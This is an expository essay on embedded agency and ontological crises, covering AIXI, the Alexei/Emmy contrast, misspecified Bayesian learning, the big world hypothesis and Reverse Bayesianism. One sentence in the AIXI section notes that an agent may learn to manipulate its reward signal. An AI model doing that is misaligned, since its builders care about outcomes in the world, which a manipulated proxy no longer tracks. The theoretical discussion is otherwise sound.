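# Embedded agency and ontological refinement: how an agent inside the world revises its own categories, and what becomes of its goals

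## Agents, models and ontologies

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so is a robot or a program running on a computer. The standard mathematical theories of rational action instead treat the agent as something outside the world that receives information from it and sends actions into it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveyed the problems that appear when theorists drop that assumption.

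One of those problems is that an agent much smaller than its world cannot start out with a complete list of the ways the world might be, so it will sometimes have to revise its categories. Humans do this too. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who made the decision did not consider the effect of burning coal on the climate. They were unaware of one of the best reasons for their choice, as Steele and Stefánsson (2021) remark in *Beyond Uncertainty*. When an agent revises its categories, it needs probabilities for possibilities it had never considered, and a goal stated in the old categories may no longer refer to anything.

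### An agent with a model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses "agent" broadly to mean any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. Decision theorists describe agents using a few components, which we can illustrate with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella, using numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The world can be in one of two states, rain or no rain, and the walker does not control which. The walker can take the umbrella or leave it, and has a model, which is a description of how acts and states together lead to outcomes. The walker thinks rain is 60% likely. The walker also has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the walker wants it. Staying dry with free hands is worth 10, staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, and getting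 wet is worth 0.

Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average. These probability-weighted averages are the expected utilities of the two acts, so a walker who maximises expected utility takes the umbrella.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes have utilities of 8, 4 and 2, the walker ranks them as before, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4, against 4 for taking it. Carrying a goal from one description of the world to another therefore requires preserving more than the ranking of outcomes.

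To see how beliefs change, suppose that the walker looks at the morning sky before deciding. That gives four possibilities. The probability that an agent assigns to a possibility is its credence, and the walker's credences might be these:

| | Rain, cloudy morning | Rain, clear morning | Dry, cloudy morning | Dry, clear morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| After seeing a clear sky | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

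The standard rule for the step from the first row to the second is conditionalization, or Bayesian updating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents it as a procedure. The agent sets to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, then multiplies the others by a common factor so that they again add up to one. Here the factor is 2.5. Leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, and the walker leaves it at home. Bayes' law expresses the same rule as a formula,

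$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)},$$

where *h* is a hypothesis and *e* the evidence. The procedure keeps ratios intact: among the possibilities with a clear morning, dry weather was three times as likely as rain before the walker looked, and it still is afterwards. Given the old credences and the evidence, nothing about the new credences remains open.

A hypothesis can be as small as "it will rain" or as large as a complete theory of physics. De Blanc separates an agent's uncertainty about which state the world is in, according to some model, from its uncertainty about which model is correct. Bayes' law applies to both, provided the agent's list included all the models from the start. Much of the work on embedded agents also makes no distinction between states and outcomes. A state then describes the whole situation, including the outcome, and the utility function assigns a number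 to each state or to each history (a sequence of states over time).

### Ontologies and how they change

An agent's ontology is the set of states, objects and categories in which its model describes the world. This is narrower than the philosophical sense of the word, the study of what exists. It helps to distinguish a model slightly from its ontology, though De Blanc uses the two terms interchangeably. Two walkers who both sort days into rainy and dry share an ontology, even if they disagree about how likely rain is. Conditionalization changes an agent's credences but never its ontology. Ontology change is any revision of the categories themselves, and it takes three forms.

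Refinement splits an existing category into finer ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *ontology identification* describes an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. The agent learns about neutrons and finds that "carbon" covers both carbon-12 and the heavier carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds. Everything the agent used to call carbon still falls under one of the finer categories, but the agent can now ask whether carbon-14 counts, which it could not ask before.

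Expansion adds a possibility that no existing category covered. Steele and Stefánsson describe a tenant who is deciding whether to keep renting or buy a flat. The tenant has considered two possibilities, that the landlord will raise the rent and that the rent will stay the same or fall. The tenant then realises that the landlord might sell, in which case the flat would no longer be for rent. Neither of the earlier possibilities includes this one, so the tenant has to add it to the list.

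In replacement, the agent adopts a model whose basic categories do not correspond to the old ones. De Blanc's example is an agent that was taught classical physics and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. If its designers give it a quantum model instead, atoms are no longer basic and may not appear in the model, so the agent cannot simply look up the temperature.

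*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) distinguishes refinement from expansion exactly, using work by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. Let Ω be the set of states and Σ the collection of events, which are the sets of states to which the agent can assign a probability. Refinement gives the agent a richer Σ on the same Ω. Expansion enlarges the state space from Ω to Ω ∪ Ω′, where Ω′ contains the newly discovered states. Replacement is hard because the old and new sets of states need not be related in any simple way, so it has no comparably tidy definition.

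Real changes often mix the three. Steele and Stefánsson's tenant might realise at the same moment that the landlord could sell, which adds a possibility, and that interest rates could rise, which splits the existing ones. The discovery of nuclear physics divided the category of carbon into isotopes and replaced indivisible atoms with assemblies of protons, neutrons and electrons.

Most of the philosophical work on changing beliefs deals with refinement and expansion. Steele and Stefánsson mention cases in which an agent also deletes possibilities, but set them aside. De Blanc, whose concern is goals, starts from replacement. The two literatures therefore overlap less than their shared subject suggests, and a result from one may not help with the other. Both start from the problem that conditionalization gives no guidance. As Pettigrew explains in *How should your beliefs change when your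 awareness grows?*, the rule calculates a new credence in a proposition from the old credence in it, and an agent has no old credence in a proposition it had never entertained.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant invented two characters who show why so much theory did not have to deal with this problem. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. He is clever enough to hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing instead. He may not know which game it is, but once he supposes that it is a particular one, he knows everything that would follow from any sequence of presses. He never needs to think about himself, because he is not in the game, and he can treat himself as an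 indivisible atom that never changes.

Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to affect, so she has no function to feed inputs into. Alexei can poke his universe and see what happens, whereas "Emmy is the universe poking itself." Which action she takes is a fact about the environment, and since she will take only one, it is hard to say what it means for that action to be better than the others. She is also too small to store an accurate, detailed model of her surroundings, partly because it would have to include Emmy in full detail, along with the model itself.

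Demski and Garrabrant draw four features of an embedded agent from the comparison.

- It has no well-defined input and output channels. The world may contain copies of Emmy that reason just as she does, and then it is unclear whether her decision settles one action or several.
- It is smaller than its environment. Bayesian updating begins with a large collection of possible worlds and crosses them off, but Emmy may be unable to store even one that is correct in every detail.
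- It can reason about itself and improve itself. Emmy then needs some assurance that the improvements will not alter her goals in ways she does not want.
- It consists of parts similar to those of the environment. Some of those parts may become capable enough to pursue ends of their own, at odds with hers.

Demski and Garrabrant warn that the features on the list overlap. For instance, Emmy can improve herself because she has parts, and there is room for copies of her because the world is much larger than she is. Her small size relative to the world matters most for ontology change, and they place the problem under the heading of building world-models that fit inside a small agent. But the problem also appears in their discussion of an agent that builds a more intelligent successor, which has to respect the goals of a predecessor that was not even using the right ontology.

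### AIXI, the standard agent outside its world

Alexei has an exact mathematical counterpart. AIXI is an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, and researchers who work on embedded agents often explain their own theories by how they depart from it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes out its rule for choosing an action in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

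Time is divided into cycles numbered 1 to *m*, where *m* is the last cycle of the agent's life and *k* is the present one. In each cycle the agent takes an action *a*, and the environment returns an observation *o* and a reward *r*. The observation might be a camera image. The reward is a number, for example +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing it and 0 in every other cycle.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that turns the agent's actions into observations and rewards, which makes it a complete hypothesis about how the environment works. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The last sum covers the programs whose output matches all the observations and rewards so far, and then one imagined future. Programs that conflict with the past drop out, as the cloudy mornings did from the walker's table.

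Every program that remains gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains this weighting, known as the Solomonoff prior, as the chance that coin flips fed to the machine as input would spell out the program. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so AIXI strongly favours simple hypotheses without excluding complicated ones. The formula omits the rescaling step of conditionalization because dividing all the weights by the same total would not change which action ranks highest.

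The square bracket holds the sum of all rewards from now until the end, which AIXI maximises. Each sum over *o* and *r* averages that total over what the agent might perceive next. Each max picks the best action at that point, given what the agent would have seen by then. The two alternate because the agent acts, looks and acts again. Chess programs search ahead in a similar way, with the opponent's strongest reply in place of the average. At the far left, arg max returns the action that begins the best plan.

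AIXI is defined so that no other agent earns more reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore describes AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, and adds that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable. Hutter calls AIXI more a definition than an algorithm. It is only limit-computable, so a program could produce a series of guesses at the right action that eventually stops changing, but nothing would indicate when it had.

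AIXI considers only computable hypotheses, but AIXI itself is not computable, so it cannot be part of any world it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic, and other writers call them Cartesian. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-authored, uses the term "decoupled" agents and counts AIXI among them. The word "embedded" can mislead, because in 2012 Hutter described AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, meaning only that it interacts with one.

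AIXI also escapes the problem of changing categories. Hutter notes that any ontology it has is implicit in its programs. One program may simulate classical atoms and another quantum fields, and AIXI includes both from the first cycle. Where anyone else would go through a revolution in physics, AIXI eliminates some programs in favour of others. Its goal also survives the change, because it refers only to the reward signal, whose format never changes. De Blanc finds this reliance on reward unsatisfactory, because an agent's builders care about what happens in the world, and reward is only a proxy for that, which the agent may learn to manipulate.

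An agent like Emmy cannot hold every hypothesis from the start, and many goals people would want to give it concern things in the world, such as diamonds or temperatures. The standard theory leaves open what fixes such an agent's beliefs and goals when its categories change. Conditionalization settles the new credences when only the evidence grows, and the utility function stays the same. But when the categories change, the old credences do not determine how likely the new possibilities are, and the old utility function may assign no value to the new states, a situation de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. There may be a rule that does for new categories what conditionalization does for new evidence. Or the old beliefs and goals may leave part of the matter undecided, so that nothing the diamond-maker believed or wanted before it knew about neutrons determines whether diamonds made of carbon-14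 meet its goal.

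## Why an agent inside the world cannot keep a fixed ontology

AIXI never needs a new category, because it starts with every computable hypothesis. An agent like Emmy cannot do the same, for four reasons: she is too small, her own model affects the world, her list of hypotheses does not include the truth, and she can compute only a limited amount. Each of these arguments proves something different, and some also apply to agents outside their world.

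### Fewer states than the world

Suppose that a world consists of *n* + *m* bits, and that *n* of those bits are the agent's memory. The world has 2<sup>*n*+*m*</sup> possible states, but the agent has only 2<sup>*n*</sup>. With *n* = 3 and *m* = 2, the agent has 8 internal states for 32 states of the world, so each internal state has to stand for four world states on average, however the agent encodes them.

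Breuer proved a version of this for physics in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995). An observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system it is part of, whether the system is classical or quantum and whether it develops deterministically or by chance. In the classical case, the reason is again counting. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary, than the whole system.

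The agent therefore has to lump world states together, but it may never have to change how it lumps them. A thermostat with one bit of memory sorts every state of the world into "too cold" and "warm enough", and can go on doing so for decades. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) gives a formal example in which a small model is enough. A model covering everything the agent could do has infinitely many states, because an agent that kept choosing the action "hold" would keep accumulating evidence about a hidden feature of its environment. But the agent in the example is a small controller that never holds for arbitrarily long. A model of the environment as that controller meets it has six states, one of which is a catch-all for actions the controller does not take. Such an agent can keep its ontology as long as its behavior stays the same. If it began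 to hold for longer, its new experiences would all fall into the catch-all state, and it would need more states.

The size argument becomes an argument for change only if we add that the agent chooses its categories before it knows which distinctions will matter. For example, an agent can save memory by grouping carbon-12 with carbon-14, and this does no harm until it needs to tell them apart to date an old bone.

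The argument also applies to the agent's model of itself. Since a complete model of Emmy's world would have to include Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant conclude that "An agent can't fit inside its own head." However, a program can contain its own complete source code by using one piece of text twice. If the instruction "print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks" is followed by a quoted copy of itself, anyone who carries it out will write down exactly what they were given. Kleene's second recursion theorem generalises this method, so that a program can obtain its own code and compute with it.

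A finite agent can contain a complete description of its program, because source code can be much shorter than the memory a program uses while it runs. But it cannot run a complete simulation of itself in step with its own operation. Some part of the agent, with *k* bits where *k* is smaller than *n*, would have to mirror all *n* bits at every moment. Its 2<sup>*k*</sup> states would then have to represent 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, which is the original problem again.

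That restriction weakens if memory is infinite, because an infinite collection can match a part of itself one to one, as the whole numbers match the even numbers. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, used Kleene's theorem to prove that it is mathematically possible for a universe to contain a computer that simulates that same universe. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) applies the same technique to tiles, and constructs a set in which large blocks of tiles behave like the single tiles they consist of. The size argument is therefore about agents with finite memory. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) lists finite memory, a finite rate of computation and a finite channel to the environment among the constraints on any physical agent.

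### A map that the builders can read

In some worlds, an agent's model would be wrong however much memory the agent had. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone trying to draw an accurate map of a road still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. If the map shows the road passing a hill on the left, they build it on the right, and vice versa, so any map the person draws will be false. This resembles the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true."

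The mapmaker can still correctly believe that the team will choose whichever side the map does not show. But this belief is about how the route depends on the map, and an ontology that contained only routes could not express it. So an agent whose categories treat the world as independent of its own model will, in some worlds, have only false hypotheses to choose from. The argument does not extend to every world, since most road builders do not choose a route in order to contradict a map.

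Opponents in a game have an interest in making each other's predictions fail. If two people playing rock-paper-scissors can each predict the other better than chance, each will change their move in response, which undermines the other's prediction. Game theorists resolve this by having each player choose every move with probability 1/3, since a player facing such an opponent loses nothing by doing the same. This solution assumes the players already know how their opponent behaves. Players who have to learn this must start by giving the opponent's actual strategy some positive probability, which game theorists call a grain of truth. If each player tries to learn the other's strategy by simulating the other, the simulations never finish, because each has to contain the other. Reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer some questions at random to avoid contradiction, solve the problem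 for players with unlimited computing power.

### A list that leaves out the truth

Realizability is the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses to which the agent gives positive probability. Many standard guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on it. An agent that can't store even one fully accurate hypothesis about its world isn't justified in assuming realizability.

A coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/4 and that it is 3/4. The agent starts out thinking them equally likely. Heads is three times as probable under the 3/4 hypothesis as under the other, so by Bayes' law each head triples the odds in favour of 3/4, and each tail divides them by three. After *h* heads and *t* tails,

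$$\ln\frac{P(3/4)}{P(1/4)}=(h-t)\ln 3 .$$

Each toss thus moves the log-odds up or down by ln 3, about 1.1, with equal chance. With probability 1, this random walk returns to zero infinitely often and passes every bound in both directions, so the agent's confidence swings between the two hypotheses forever.

| Heads minus tails | −6 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the 3/4 hypothesis | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

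The agent spends little of this time in doubt. After 10,000 tosses, the typical gap between heads and tails is about 100, and there is a 96% chance that it is at least 6. A gap of 6 is enough to make the agent more than 99.8% sure of a false hypothesis. Its predictions were better before it saw any evidence, when it averaged 1/4 and 3/4 to get the correct probability of heads, 1/2.

Statisticians have long known of such cases. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gave an example in which the agent's posterior distribution (its updated credences) does not converge in any sense. *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025) describes a close relative of the coin case, with two equally wrong models of a fair coin, one of which puts the probability of heads at 0.45. The result is paradoxical, according to *likelihood ratio model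 selection* (2020), because the two models explain the data equally well, yet on any particular long run of data the posterior concentrates on one of them, as if at random.

Demski and Garrabrant list other guarantees that can fail without realizability:

- The agent's probabilities may not be calibrated. When the coin agent is nearly sure of 3/4, it expects heads about 75% of the time and gets it 50% of the time.
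- Its estimates of statistics such as an average may be arbitrarily bad.
- Its estimates of latent variables, which are quantities that a model posits but does not observe, may be bad. The coin's bias is one.
- It may fail to identify what causes what.

The agent's beliefs can swing forever only if the best hypotheses are tied. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that when the truth is not among the hypotheses, the posterior concentrates around those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. This divergence measures how much predictive accuracy an agent loses by using a hypothesis in place of the truth. For the fair coin, 1/4 and 3/4 are equally far from the truth. If the agent had considered 1/4 and 0.6 instead, it would have settled on 0.6, and its error would have been harder to notice. An agent may also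 fail to settle on the best available hypothesis. Grünwald and Langford found classification problems in which the Bayesian posterior does not get down to the error rate of the best classifier under consideration, however much data arrives.

One guarantee does survive. Suppose that we score an agent's predictions by adding up the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each thing that happened, so that lower is better. The probability that a Bayesian gives to a whole sequence of evidence *e* is an average over its hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities π(*h*). It is therefore at least π(*h*) times the probability that any one hypothesis *h* gave to *e*. Taking logarithms,

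$$-\ln P(e)\;\le\;-\ln P(e\mid h)+\ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)} .$$

Over its whole life, the agent does worse than *h* by at most ln(1/π(*h*)), a property that Demski and Garrabrant call relative bounded loss. For the coin agent this is ln 2, or about 0.69 in total, however many times it tosses the coin. (The result of Grünwald and Langford does not contradict this, because they counted classification errors and not logarithmic loss.)

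The guarantee only compares the agent with hypotheses on its own list. Both coin hypotheses have an average loss of 0.84 per toss, compared with 0.69 for someone who knows the coin is fair, and the total gap grows without limit. If the agent added the hypothesis of 1/2, with the same starting weight as the other two, the odds in favour of that hypothesis would typically exceed a million to one after 200 tosses. But conditionalization cannot add a hypothesis, even when the evidence suggests that the agent's list is a bad one, as when outcomes it gives a 75% chance keep happening only half the time.

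### Knowing the laws but not their consequences

An agent could have the true hypothesis on its list and still be unable to make full use of it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent much smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, yet be able to work out the consequences only very approximately. The size argument does not rule this out, because a world with a huge number of states may obey short laws. An environment with a short description can require extensive computation to predict (*From Grind to Grasp*, 2026).

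*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses Conway's Game of Life to illustrate the kind of world that could contain an agent. The game consists of an infinite grid of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The rule fits in a sentence or two, but using it to find one cell's colour 100 steps ahead requires the current colours of 40,401 cells, a 201 × 201 square.

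Uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs is called logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for it, because an ideal Bayesian is certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows. Demski and Garrabrant explain why an agent can't solve this by assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and updating each time it proves one. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. The agent therefore starts without a single correct hypothesis, and its beliefs swing wildly as it proves more theorems, much as they did with the coin. Logical induction, an early attempt at a better approach, requires only that nobody can exploit the agent with bets that are quick to compute.

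The agent also has trouble learning from ordinary evidence. To update on an observation, it needs to know how probable each hypothesis made that observation. If it can't calculate what a hypothesis predicts, it doesn't know how strongly the observation supports that hypothesis.

An agent in this position has a reason to look for categories that require less computation to reason with. In the Game of Life, a glider is a pattern of five black cells that reappears every four steps, shifted diagonally by one cell. An agent that has this concept can use one addition to predict where a glider will be after 400 steps, provided nothing gets in its way. Acquiring the concept changes the agent's ontology without teaching it anything new about the laws of its world. Human models of tables and chairs save effort in a similar way. Demski and Garrabrant warn that models at different levels of detail do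 not match perfectly and may contradict one another. A contradiction may be harmless, since the coarser model is only an approximation, or it may mean that one of the models needs revision. Standard probability theory is little help in determining which is the case.

For environments with finitely many hidden states, Nixon (2026) makes the link between an agent's capacity and its categories exact in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*. Nixon fixes a class of small controllers, each with at most *m* internal states and a limited number of steps to act in. Two histories belong to the same category if no controller in the class could tell them apart by what it observed afterwards. These categories form the unique smallest set that preserves everything those controllers could observe. A smaller class of controllers gives the same categories or coarser ones. A controller with one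 internal state can listen at the first step and open a door at the second if it has a clock, but not otherwise. Giving an agent more internal states or a clock can therefore split its categories even if the environment doesn't change.

Nixon's exact guarantee covers goals that concern what the agent sees and does, but not rewards that depend on hidden facts. In a standard test problem called Tiger, an agent gains 10 points for opening the right door and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger behind it. Nixon's bound on how much value the simplified categories might lose is too weak to be useful there. Maximising diamonds is the same kind of goal, because it depends on what is in the world and not on what the agent observes.

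### The big world hypothesis

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from reward, have reached a similar view by another route. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. If so, learning means tracking rather than memorising, as *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) puts it. A courier who can't remember a whole city can keep a good map of the current district in mind and replace it when moving to the next.

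The courier has to keep learning even though the city stays the same. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (2025), which studies prediction with a limited capacity to retain information, likewise notes that continual learning is useful in unchanging settings. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides an agent's prediction error into two parts. One part comes from information missing from the agent's memory. The other comes from failing to make the best use of the information in memory, and it is the only part that better reasoning can remove.

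How much a larger memory helps an agent depends on how fast the world's complexity grows with it. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) proves that if memory grows faster than complexity, a simple learning rule approaches the performance of an ideal Bayesian. It also proves that if memory grows no faster than complexity, and the agent's prior does not concentrate on a few possibilities, performance eventually gets worse as both grow.

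Much of this work assumes that the agent is limited, but Lewandowski and colleagues derive a limit from the fact that the agent is inside its environment. Their agent is an automaton that occupies a finite region of a world able to run any computation, such as the Game of Life. Its capacity is finite however large the region, so there are always patterns of behaviour it cannot produce. They also prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal, but only if its objective is what they call interactivity. An agent's interactivity is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable given its past. In the practical version of the measure, an agent whose predictions stop changing scores zero by definition, so the theorem gives little reason to think that an agent that wants to keep a room warm must keep learning.

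Neural networks were tested on the objective in a setting where the agent observes only its own actions. Deep networks with ReLU, a standard nonlinear component, collapsed, while deep linear networks kept working and did better with more layers. These results are about learning algorithms and don't show how often an agent would need new categories.

The same is true of much of the research on big worlds. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, the set of labels stays fixed while the data behind them change, so the learner tracks those changes within one ontology. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to the subject. Its agent faces infinitely many possible histories and isn't given a fixed state space, so it has to construct a small set of abstract states. On the whole, though, the big world hypothesis is a stronger argument for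 constantly changing beliefs than for constantly changing categories.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with a rival, the platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which predicts that the internal representations of neural networks converge as the networks grow. If they converge on the process that generates reality, an agent's ontology might eventually stop changing in the respects that matter to it. The size argument cannot rule this out, because it limits only the number of states an agent can distinguish. Whether the important regularities of the world are simple enough for the agent to represent is an empirical question.

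### Limited agents outside their world

An agent outside its world can face a change of ontology too, so embeddedness may seem beside the point. De Blanc's agent can no longer identify temperature when its designers replace its model, and the example does not depend on where the agent is. Similarly, if Alexei had a poor memory and his video game were enormous, he would have to lump game states together, might have no true hypothesis about the game, and could not work out everything that followed from its rules.

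The objection is correct that the arguments from size, missing hypotheses and limited computation all rest on the agent's limits, which an agent can have whether or not it is embedded. But an embedded agent must have them relative to its world, because a part cannot have more states than the whole. In ordinary reinforcement learning, as Lewandowski and colleagues point out, a designer can in principle enlarge the agent until it is larger than its environment.

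The agent's location matters more directly for self-reference. If Alexei uses the controller to publish a map, characters in the game can react to it and make it false, but they can't do this to his private beliefs because only his button presses reach the game. Emmy's beliefs are physical states of her world, so anyone who can inspect her can react to them. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an interviewer can read the source code of an applicant for a security guard job, and so may know whether the applicant would steal.

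### A prior that already contains every program

Another objection is that the Solomonoff prior already solves the problem, because it includes every computable hypothesis. An agent that uses this prior also has a lifetime loss at most ln 1,024, or about 6.9, greater than that of any 10-bit hypothesis, even if the world is not computable.

That guarantee covers predictions. Demski and Garrabrant reported in 2019 that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assumed realizability, and that nobody knew whether AIXI performs well without it. No agent inside a computable world can run the full calculation, either. In a comment on *Embedded World-Models*, a MIRI reader argued that this makes the ideal a poor guide. Any method of averaging over programs that an agent can carry out is itself a program on the list, so the ideal describes only the extra benefit of doing the averaging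 uncomputably. A strong chess player is not, even approximately, consulting every possible player and weighting their advice by past results, though they may play much as if they were.

Another reader replied that searching every possible chess game is also impossible, yet a program that searches a few moves ahead and roughly evaluates the resulting positions plays well. The first reader answered that many infinite series converge to π, but some are much closer than others after the same number of terms. So the fact that a practical method is a cut-off version of the ideal does not explain why it works.

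Hutter has considered agents whose hypotheses and policies are limited in length and running time. Such an agent has a finite list of programs, which excludes any that are too long or too slow. If the agent later gets a faster computer, it can add some of them, and the universal prior gives each a starting weight based on its length. But to adjust that weight to the evidence, the agent has to run the new program against everything observed so far, and a small agent may have kept only a summary of its past, in the old categories.

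## How beliefs should change when categories are split or added

Hutter's limited agent can calculate a new program's starting weight from its length, but a person who suddenly thinks of a new possibility has no such formula for assigning it a probability. Philosophers and economists call coming to recognize new possibilities awareness growth, and the term covers both refinement (splitting a category) and expansion (adding one).

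Conditionalization cannot supply credences for new categories, since it only adjusts old ones. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2013) starts from the observation that evidence can only shrink a Bayesian agent's universe by ruling out possibilities, while real discoveries enlarge it. Columbus could allow for drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a new continent.

Pettigrew points out that some Bayesians already have an answer. They hold that the evidence alone determines what one should believe, whatever one believed before. In one version, one should adopt the least opinionated credences that fit the evidence. With no evidence, these are 1/3 each for three possibilities and 1/4 each for four. Everyone else needs a rule that connects the new credences to the old ones.

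### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known candidate is Reverse Bayesianism, which Karni and Vierø proposed and named. If an agent's awareness grows and it learns nothing else, then for any two old propositions *A* and *B*,

$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)},$$

where *P* gives its credences before the change and *P*<sup>+</sup> its credences afterwards. The philosopher Richard Bradley defended a very general version in a 2017 book, *Decision Theory with a Human Face*. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, quotes Bradley's reasoning about refinement, which is that finding one's categories too coarse is no reason to change one's credences in the coarse categories themselves. So refinement should leave the old credences exactly as they were, and expansion should shrink them all by the same factor.

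Pettigrew's examples concern the politics of someone called Jan. A friend who divides people only into left and right has a credence of 4/5 that Jan is on the left and 1/5 that Jan is on the right. The friend then becomes aware of a second political axis, from libertarian to authoritarian, which splits each category in two. Under the rule, the two left-wing categories must add up to 4/5 and the two right-wing ones to 1/5. All three rows of this table comply:

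| Left-libertarian | Left-authoritarian | Right-libertarian | Right-authoritarian | Libertarian in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/20 | 8/20 | 2/20 | 2/20 | 1/2 |
| 15/20 | 1/20 | 3/20 | 1/20 | 9/10 |
| 1/20 | 15/20 | 1/20 | 3/20 | 1/10 |

The rule preserves the friend's old beliefs but does not constrain beliefs about the new distinction, so the friend's credence that Jan is a libertarian could be anything from 0 to 1.

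For expansion, suppose that the friend begins with three options, liberal, centrist and conservative, and then thinks of a fourth, that Jan is a leftist. If the new option gets a credence of *x*, the rule multiplies each of the others by 1 − *x*:

| | Leftist | Liberal | Centrist | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | not considered | 3/12 | 2/12 | 7/12 |
| *x* = 1/13 | 1/13 | 3/13 | 2/13 | 7/13 |
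| *x* = 1/5 | 3/15 | 3/15 | 2/15 | 7/15 |
| *x* = 2/5 | 8/20 | 3/20 | 2/20 | 7/20 |

The old options stay in the proportion 3 to 2 to 7 throughout. If the friend later learned that Jan is not a leftist, conditionalization would turn any of the last three rows back into the first, which is where the rule gets its name. The rule does not determine *x*.

Karni and Vierø accept that their theory does not predict the probability of new events, but deny that this makes it worse than ordinary Bayesianism, which does not determine an agent's first credences either. The comparison is fair but limited, because an agent whose awareness keeps growing has to repeatedly choose credences that the theory leaves open, while an ordinary Bayesian has to do so only once.

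### The preferences behind the rule

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. They take the acts open to an agent and the consequences it is aware of, and define a state by specifying which consequence every act would have. Two acts and two consequences therefore make four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, five new states are added to the original four, which is an expansion. If it discovers a third act instead, the change is a refinement, because each original state splits in two according to what the new act would lead to, making eight states.

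At each level of awareness, the agent maximises expected utility, and further axioms connect its preferences at one level to those at the next. The axiom of invariant risk preferences requires the agent to rank lotteries over the old consequences as before. If it preferred a sure $10 to a coin toss for $25, it must still do so after discovering something new. Awareness consistency applies to expansion. If two acts have the same consequences as each other in every new state, the agent must rank them as it did when it knew only the old states. Projection consistency is the counterpart for refinement, with each old state replaced by the group of finer states it has become.

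To see how such axioms fix the ratios, suppose Jan's friend can have one of two tickets. One is worth 3 units of utility if Jan is a conservative, the other is worth 7 if Jan is a liberal, and both are otherwise worth nothing. With credences of 7/12 and 3/12, each ticket has an expected utility of 21/12, so the friend is indifferent. The friend then realises that Jan might be a leftist. Neither ticket pays out in that case, so by awareness consistency the friend must remain indifferent. That requires 3 × *P*<sup>+</sup>(conservative) = 7 × *P*<sup>+</sup>(liberal), which keeps the ratio at 7 to 3. Anyone who breaks the rule will change their mind about some such pair of tickets. The theorem shows what follows from ruling out such changes, but the rule's critics dispute whether they are irrational.

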